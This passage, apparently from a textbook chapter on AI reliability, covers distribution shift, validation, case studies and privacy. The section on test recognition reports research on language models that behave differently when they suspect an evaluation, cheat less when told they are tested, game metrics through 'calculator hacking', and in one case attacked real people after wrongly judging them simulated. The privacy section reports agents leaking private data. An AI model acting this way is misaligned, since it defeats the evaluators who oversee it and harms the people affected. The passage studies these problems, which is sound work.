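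Ben-David and colleagues expect the labels to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for identifying nouns and verbs in different kinds of text, one of their examples, but less so for a hospital that has changed its treatments. Efforts to reduce the divergence can also raise the best combined error. Developers sometimes train a network to represent source and target data in the same way, which lowers the part of the bound they can measure. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best combined error was much higher with features from one such method than with those from an ordinary pretrained network.

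Language models have a similar problem with facts that don't appear in the text. For example, two hospitals might write identical notes about patients who receive different care at home. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that correcting only for visible differences between old and new texts can make performance estimates too optimistic.

### Shortcut learning

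Some models fail under shift because they never learned the intended task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved.

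The same thing happens with real data. Models that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach. One model detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions.

An ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that both parts may then contain the same artefact. If the training scans show the metal token, the test scans will too. To find the shortcut, a tester has to guess what it might be and collect cases in which it gives the wrong answer.

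Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend building models on the causes of an outcome, because causes still predict it when other correlations break. This would rule out the metal token, but causes alone are not enough in medicine. A symptom is an effect of a disease, as Mukundan and colleagues note, but it is still good evidence for a diagnosis.

### Underspecification

Training data may not determine which rule a model learns, even when they contain no easy shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard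 deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photos gave little indication of how well it would do on pixelated ones.

They also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth. A hospital with the fifth type could not have used the standard test results to choose between them.

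The remedy depends on whether the problem is underspecification or a shortcut that improves test scores. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model that relies on the ink will do better on test images from the same clinics. Retraining with another seed won't help, because training rewards use of the ink whatever the seed. If the training procedure is underspecified, some copies of the model may already behave as intended, and a developer can test them under the new conditions and pick one that does, without losing accuracy on the old test set.

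### Confidence after a shift

Calibration measured before a shift need not hold after it. If the model in the clinic example gives risk scores, and only the prevalence changes, the correct adjustment is

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness in the new clinic ÷ odds of illness in the old clinic)

A score of 50% means odds of 1. When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the odds become 1 × (0.0204 ÷ 0.25) = 0.08, which is a risk of about 7.5%. A doctor who still takes the score to mean a 50% risk would overestimate the risk more than sixfold.

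Conformal prediction offers a stronger guarantee than calibration, but it also depends on the data staying the same. It adds a range to any model's prediction. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay and wants ranges that contain the true figure 95% of the time. It takes 99 former patients whose data were not used in training, sorts the model's errors on them by size, and finds that the 95th smallest is three days. For each new patient, it reports the prediction plus or minus three days.

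This works if the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide. If the hospital starts admitting patients with more complicated conditions, the patients are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. Even without a shift, the 95% is an average, so the ranges may contain the true figure less often for some groups.

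*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a weighted version that repairs the guarantee when only the inputs have changed. Each former patient gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

If people over 80 made up 10% of the earlier patients and make up 30% of the new ones, the error for each earlier patient over 80 counts three times, and the error for each of the other earlier patients counts 0.78 times.

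The repair assumes that the chance of each outcome for a given record is the same as before, and that every kind of new patient occurred among the old ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that the guarantee is exact only if the weights are known. In practice, hospitals would have to estimate them, for instance with a classifier that separates old records from new ones. A similar method exists for label shift, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), but weights calculated from inputs can't correct for concept shift.

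When the old data contain too few cases similar to the new patient, the weighted method gives no usable range. It cannot give a finite range with a 95% guarantee if the new patient's weight is more than 5% of the total. For example, if 99 former patients each have a weight of 1 and the new patient has a weight of 10, the new patient makes up 10 ÷ 109, or 9%, of the total.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods for producing ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using seven engineering datasets. Without a shift, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under severe shifts, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data or a jet engine with a new type of fault, average coverage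 fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range.

The weighted conformal method's ranges contained the true value for close to 95% of the cases it answered, but it declined to answer 85% of cases on average. Giving it the exact weights didn't help. On the concrete data, its ranges contained the true value for only 67% of the few cases it answered. Declining to answer is a sensible response to unfamiliar cases, but an engineer then needs another way to decide about most of them.

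Developers could not solve the problem by tuning on old data. Settings that improved results on the old data also tended to improve them under mild shift, but under severe shift the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.04. Some methods reached full coverage, but their ranges were twice as wide as the whole spread of outcomes, too wide to be useful to an engineer.

### Language models and changing users

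People's use of chatbots changes over time and differs between groups. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with prompts that users sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They trained small open models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on another. They then compared each model's answers with those of a copy trained on prompts like those in the test, using GPT-4o to judge which were better.

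| Difference between training and test prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 88% | 1% |

The study's headline figure is that models lost an average of 73% of comparisons. A model can lose a comparison with an answer that is only slightly worse, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The effect of time was small, with wins nearly as common as losses.

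The results for user groups are harder to interpret. By the study's main measure of similarity, on which 1 means identical, prompts from different user groups were more alike (0.61) than prompts from different periods (0.54), yet the models lost twice as many comparisons when the shift was between user groups. The size of a measured shift is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. The user-group losses may have been higher because the time-shifted models shared some of their training period with their competitors, or because heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so the competitor may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

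The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the others. The results are most relevant to companies that train a small model on their own customers' questions. They don't show how the much larger general-purpose models of late 2026 perform.

### Do scale and broad training data solve the problem?

The web contains cartoons, blurred photos and many kinds of English, so much of what used to count as a shift is no longer new to a model trained on a large part of it. Results for images support this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), models trained on both images and text took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy under shift. The best reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a similarly large collection without text. This gap suggests that training on text helps, in addition to training on more data.

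However, the usual benchmarks may exaggerate the progress. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) found that the blur, noise and compression in a standard test from 2019 are common in web training data, so a high score might reflect familiarity rather than an ability to handle anything new. They created six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny tiles or covering it with pieces of other images. One large model trained on web data identified 99.8% of the ordinary pictures but only 24.6% of those covered with pieces of other images.

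Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most distortions. This strongly supports the optimistic view, because the models had almost certainly not seen such pictures before. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

A model may handle blurred photos well because it generalises well or because it was trained on a million of them. The difference often doesn't matter to a user until the model meets a kind of change for which there were no photos to train on. Testers can also miss the difference if their test is too similar to the training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports this problem in a widely used set of robot tasks.

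Shortcuts are the clearest weakness of relying on scale. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 open models that match pictures with text. One task was distinguishing city cars from country cars, each pasted onto a city or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. They recorded accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Model size correlated with accuracy on ordinary photos (0.68) but barely with accuracy on the worst combination (0.05). Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ordinary photos scored 31%, which is worse than guessing, 74% and 86% on the worst combination.

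Sarridis and colleagues also compared larger and smaller versions of otherwise identical models. The larger version was better on ordinary photos in 25 of 26 comparisons. On the cars, it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and worse by 4.2 points on average. This suggests that size doesn't reliably help, but it isn't enough to show that size does harm.

More training data did help, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did careful selection. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 79% on the worst combination, against 54% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, which goes too far because the models trained on the two collections also differed in design. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently. In *Chimera* (2025), though, larger models tended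 to rely more on shortcuts when answering questions about diagrams, partly because they could recall the answer without using the diagram.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found that ten current image-and-text models did worse when common objects appeared in unusual forms or in the background of a scene. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers used low scores from other models to select the difficult pictures.

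Broad data helps most with covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the right answer stays the same. It helps much less with label and concept shift. Text from the web doesn't contain the share of ill people in a particular clinic this month, or the effect of a drug the clinic started using last week. A general-purpose model could use such facts if it were given them, but the clinic would first have to measure them.

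## Validation across conditions

A clinic has to test a model on its own patients to learn how well it works for them. This is validation, which means gathering evidence that a system meets its requirements for a specific intended use. Validation is external if the data come from a place, time or population not represented in the data used to build the model. Pan and colleagues call the conditions in which a claim of reliability holds the "operational envelope". The envelope covers the intended users, inputs and tools, and the drift and attacks the designers expect.

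### From old records to live use

Suppose a company wants to sell the hospital risk model to ten hospitals and has old records from all of them. A thorough validation has seven steps:

1. State the conditions of use: which wards, patients and record systems the model is for, and what staff will do when it raises an alarm.
2. Sample those conditions. Draw patients at random from each hospital's admissions list, including nights, weekends and patients with incomplete records.
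3. Split the data by site, time and group instead of at random. Train on nine hospitals, test on the tenth, and repeat until every hospital has had its turn. Then train on older admissions and test on newer ones. Keep all of one patient's records on the same side of the split.
4. Report the results for every condition, and name the worst one.
5. Run the model silently beside current practice. It scores live patients, but staff don't see the scores.
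6. Monitor the model after release.
7. Validate it again after each update.

Holding out each hospital in turn for testing produces ten slightly different models, and the company will probably sell an eleventh, trained on all the data. The results show how well the training method works at a new hospital, but the eleventh model itself still needs to be tested at a site that supplied no records.

The silent run catches faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a database may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory returned it two hours later. In a test on those records, the model has the result as soon as the sample is taken, but on a live ward it has to produce a score without it during those two hours.

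### How many cases each condition needs

Reporting every condition takes a lot of data. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy measured on n cases is about

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ n)

If a model is 90% accurate on 1,000 cases, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points. If the cases are spread evenly over ten hospitals, each has 100, and the margin for any one hospital is 5.9 points.

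| Cases per hospital | Cases in total | Margin at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | 4,000 | ±2.9 points |
| 900 | 9,000 | ±2.0 points |

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends only on the patients who deteriorate. If 10% do, each hospital contributes ten such patients to the sample of 1,000. A model that catches eight of the ten could have a true sensitivity between 44% and 97%.

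Even if the model were exactly 90% accurate at all ten hospitals, chance alone would put the lowest measured accuracy at about 85%. When a hospital's figure is low, a company should collect more cases there before blaming the patients or equipment, but it shouldn't dismiss the figure as chance.

Testing more patients from the same ten hospitals doesn't remove the uncertainty about accuracy at an eleventh. If true accuracy averages 90% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of four points, a 95% range for the next hospital would run from about 80% to nearly 100%, even with unlimited patients at each of the ten. Narrowing that range further would require data from more hospitals.

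### Monitoring and updates

Once staff act on the alarms, they change the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge the model. In the original test, the model flagged 80 of the 100 patients who deteriorated and raised 90 false alarms. If nurses prevent half of the 80 from deteriorating, the records will show only 60 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of alarms that look genuine falls from 47% to 24%, although the model is as good as before and the ward is safer. A hospital can reduce the problem by introducing the model on different wards at different dates and comparing the wards, or by counting emergency treatment as an outcome.

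Small declines take a long time to detect. At a hospital where 20 patients deteriorate each month, detecting a drop in sensitivity with reasonable confidence takes about six weeks if it falls from 80% to 60%, but about 21 months if it falls from 80% to 75%. By then the supplier has probably updated the model, and the hospital has to start collecting data again.

An update can invalidate earlier results, so Mukundan and colleagues want the people responsible to write down in advance who has the authority to suspend use and which changes, such as a new model, patient population or workflow, require a new validation.

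Medical device law used to suit software that changes every few months poorly, because a significant change could require a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, the plan for the hospital model might allow retraining on new records if sensitivity stays above 80% at every test site, but it would not cover extending the model to children.

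Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", which would require another assessment. Under both rules, part of the regulator's job becomes judging the test that an update will have to pass, instead of the finished update. The rules work only if that test can detect a bad update, and a test with ten deteriorating patients per hospital would not be sensitive enough.

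### Three kinds of validity

Good predictions at every hospital still don't settle what a prediction means or what anyone may do with it. Mukundan and colleagues separate three questions about the evidence:

- Construct validity: does the output measure what people take it to measure?
- Internal validity: does the evidence support the claimed relationship in the setting studied? Researchers usually apply the term to claims about causes, but Mukundan and colleagues also use it for faults such as leaked test data and biased selection.
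- External validity: does the evidence carry over to the people, places, times and workflows in which the system will be used?

The main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically with a model that predicts who will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The model did well on past employees, but this supports only forecasts about people the company had already chosen to hire. The data contain no outcomes for applicants the company would once have rejected, which is a gap in external validity. Whether people stay also depends on working conditions and other job offers, so the score doesn't measure diligence. An accurate forecast also doesn't show that rejecting people with low scores would improve recruitment.

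Internal validity can fail even when predictions are good. Suppose university results depend on an entrance test with a weight of 0.5 and on the quality of a student's school with a weight of 0.3. If a model uses only the test, it will give it the weight

0.5 + 0.3 × (covariance of test score and school quality ÷ variance of test score)

If the fraction in brackets is 0.6, the weight is 0.68, of which 0.18 reflects better schools. The model may still predict results well, but a university that treats the whole weight as evidence of ability will underrate students from poor schools.

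When a language model summarises medical records, small changes in wording can damage construct validity. Changing "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy", for example, presents a suspicion as fact. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is old, and current models may do much better, but the example still shows why testers have to count omissions and changes of meaning separately from overall quality.

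The three questions form part of a proposed document, the Validity Case, in which an institution sets out each claim it relies on, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the use this evidence permits. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do, and the organisation using it has to show that this evidence applies locally. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

| Finding | What follows |
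|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution reformulates or withdraws it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | It gathers more evidence, narrows the use or holds off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | It may use the system only in that way, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | It suspends the affected use and reconsiders past decisions |

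The employer would have to stop describing applicants as lacking diligence, and could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about applicants in general and the policy's effects. A conventional test report might have stated that the model was accurate and left managers to decide how to interpret and use its results.

As Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases improve decisions. They also warn that a completed template is no assurance by itself. Because they reject a universal accuracy threshold, assessors would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and might disagree about the same system. The table's main advantage is that missing evidence has a consequence, whereas under many existing procedures a company can describe a gap as a limitation and carry on.

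### The sepsis model

Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is useful because early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted, though few outsiders had tested it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

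In pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's sepsis model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alarms in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight alarms was for a patient who had sepsis.

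Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. That is a fair objection, but it also means the original figures were of little use to a hospital that hadn't tuned the model. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now recommended training it on each hospital's own data and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

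A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), tested Epic's original model at different points in the hospital stays of about 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It seemed to be detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, which is a problem with construct validity. An accurate alarm may not be useful if the doctor has already acted, so a test of an early-warning system should count only the warnings that come before then.

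### Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has far more evidence than most AI providers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

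Both sets of facts can be true because an average over all miles mostly reflects the conditions in which the cars drive most, and closed freeway lanes account for very few miles. The injury figure would not have included these incidents anyway because, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing collided. A test for this fault needs its own metric, such as how often a car enters a closed lane.

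Pan and colleagues warn against treating incident reports as failure rates when nobody has recorded how often the system was exposed to the same situation. Five mistaken entries into closures would be a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 if Waymo's cars had encountered 10,000 closures, but 1 in 10 if they had encountered 50. The reports don't give the number encountered, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is. Suspending freeway rides while continuing in cities was still a sensible response, since the evidence for city driving is much stronger.

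### Chatbots and voting

Voting questions have official answers, but validating an AI system's responses to them is difficult because those answers depend on where and when someone asks. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines, polling places and postal voting rules differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change from one election to the next.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services. The study covered 151,872 answers about 63 races, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The public broadcaster NPR reported the October results. According to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), about 14% of answers on voting logistics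 were wrong or outdated, including one in three from Anthropic's Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go to vote on the wrong day, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report.

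Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send questions to the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results through the ordinary website. A 2024 Las Vegas Sun article on an earlier test by about 50 experts included the same caveat about developer interfaces.

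Anthropic is right that voters use the website and that a test of one configuration doesn't automatically apply to another. But either side can settle this by sending the same questions through both configurations on the same days and publishing the differences. The nonprofit's comparison is some evidence that the interface explains little of Claude's error rate, though Anthropic is better placed than anyone to show otherwise.

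*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an independent study by De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), describes its test conditions unusually well. The researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on, and compared the answers with official sources. They chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results show how the models perform under difficult conditions rather than across the whole country. They also asked leading questions about disputed election claims, and the models mostly refuted those claims.

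| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Across all six models, the figures were 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. An English-only test would have missed the worst condition for every model. About 12% of the English answers were wrong or outdated, close to the nonprofit's 14%, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear.

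Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points for GPT-5.5 and nearly 8 for the weaker models. Four of the six scored between 61% and 66%, too close for the study to rank those four. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and describe the differences between models as indicative. They collected five models' answers through developer interfaces but Meta's by hand from its chatbot, so they warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

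An AI tool can have a low error rate and still give incomplete answers. CyberScoop reported on a study that tested two AI tools in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026 and found that their error rates had dropped to zero. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter using such a list might not learn that another candidate is running, even though every name on it is correct.

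### When a model recognises a test

Validation assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is less safe for language models, which often recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within months.

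A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem for validation only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term evaluation invariance for the desired property, which is that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic reported that recognition of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company's report gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

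*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. In a test environment that tempted models to cheat, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The same statement barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

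Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may explain the change in Fable 5.2, because the added sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured. Since the error may go either way, developers can't correct test scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

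A model may also mistake real life for a test. During a cyber-security evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

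The most direct remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take anonymised conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. The researchers use the counts to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the forecasts against its real conversations. Models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in these simulations as in real use.

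The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where a type of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Its estimates of frequency were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were not better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast rate of 1.7.

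Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment. The main study excludes business customers, developer traffic and conversations with attached files. Outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI's data is private, but OpenAI researchers tried the same method on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Those forecasts were weaker but still informative.

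### Can a finite test cover an open-ended system?

People can ask a general-purpose chatbot anything, and an agent can meet websites that didn't exist when its developer tested it, so nearly all possible cases remain untested. Mukundan and colleagues argue more carefully that although anyone can write down a probability distribution over all possible conversations, nothing guarantees that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the model's last answer and on the design of the interface. An average test score therefore can't guarantee performance in use unless the link between the two is justified.

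No test can cover every future case. A drug trial doesn't include all future patients, but doctors rely on it because it sampled patients like theirs. Last month's conversations can serve as a similar sample for testing a chatbot. Such a sample is inadequate for rare and serious harms. A misbehaviour that occurs once in a million replies would probably not appear in a sample of 100,000, yet users of a service that produces a billion replies a day would see it about 1,000 times daily. Old conversations also stop representing new ones when a new model makes people use the chatbot differently.

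A common reply is to permit only the uses that someone has tested. This is feasible for voting questions. Fifteen questions in 50 states and two languages make 1,500 combinations. If a chatbot gave 300 independent answers for each combination without an error, the 3/n rule would put the error rate for each below about 1%. This would take 450,000 answers for each version of the chatbot, about three times as many as the nonprofit's study collected, and a large company could easily afford it. The test would still cover only opening questions in typical wording, so follow-up questions would need their own sample.

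Narrowing a system's use works only if something enforces the limit. Waymo can keep its cars off the freeway, but a chatbot provider that merely tells people to check voting information elsewhere probably won't change what they do. For this reason, Mukundan and colleagues want limits built into interfaces and staff procedures. The provider could have the software recognise voting questions and link to the state's election website. In the study CyberScoop describes, the AI tools did so less than 40% of the time. This software would need testing too, but testing it is a much smaller task than validating every answer.

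Narrowing a system's permitted uses takes away some that might have been safe, and some people will turn to a less careful provider. For a general-purpose chatbot, it also means replacing the claim that the whole system is valid with separate claims about particular uses, each with its own evidence. A hospital might have good evidence that a language model can draft letters to patients if a doctor reads each one before it goes out. If busy doctors start sending the letters unread, the hospital has moved to a use that nobody has validated, even though the model hasn't changed.

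## Privacy

A letter that a language model drafts for a patient can be accurate in every detail and still reach the wrong person. That would be a privacy failure, but not the one described earlier, in which an outsider used a risk score to work out that a man's record was in the training data. People use "privacy" for at least three demands on an AI system:

- **Lawful handling:** whoever collects and uses personal data has a legal basis for doing so.
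- **Secrecy of the training data:** nobody can recover those data, or find out whose they were, from the finished model.
- **Proper flow during use:** the system passes on what it learns from its users only to people who should have it.

### Meeting one demand and failing another

An AI assistant can violate a user's privacy without revealing any of its training data. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she has epilepsy so that it can book her appointments with a neurologist. Later she asks it to tell her manager that she will be away on Thursday morning, and it writes that she is seeing her neurologist, which she wanted to keep from him. The model could not have memorised this during training, which ended long before she mentioned her condition.

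The assistant violated what is usually called contextual integrity, an idea Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), the norms for sharing information depend on the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, and the "transmission principle", the terms on which the information is shared. The same sentence would have been fine in a message to the neurologist's receptionist, so a list of secret facts can't show when sharing one is appropriate.

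A company could also copy posts from medical forums without a legal basis, which is unlawful even if it trains its model so carefully that nobody can recover a single post. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one possible basis is a "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, sets out three conditions for this basis in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a real and lawful interest, the use of personal data must be necessary for it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. If a model built without personal data would serve the purpose just as well, the use is not necessary. An auditor checks the legal basis from the company's records, because no experiment on the finished model can show how the company obtained its data.

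### Agents that tell the wrong person

Agents often read from one application and write to another, which gives them many chances to share private information with people who don't need it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp, filled with invented data. In one task, someone in human resources asks for an update on a job candidate. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check and included it in the message to the hiring manager, who didn't need it.

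The study covered 12 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. The table shows five of them.

| Model and software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
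| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The software made a difference of about ten percentage points for the same model. Agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details on average, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to respond more to how secret a fact looks than to who will read it.

These leak rates do not represent ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. That selection may raise leak rates most for models that resemble GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between agents is more informative than the absolute figures.

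*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 slightly older agents, 12 of which leaked in more than half of 117 difficult scenarios. Refusals can make an agent's leak rate look lower. One agent leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so it leaked in 32% of the tasks it attempted (18.8 ÷ 58.1). Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and still included everything the recipient needed in 81.2%. Three simple interventions reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents more useful, which suggests much of this leakage is avoidable.

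### Extracting memorised text

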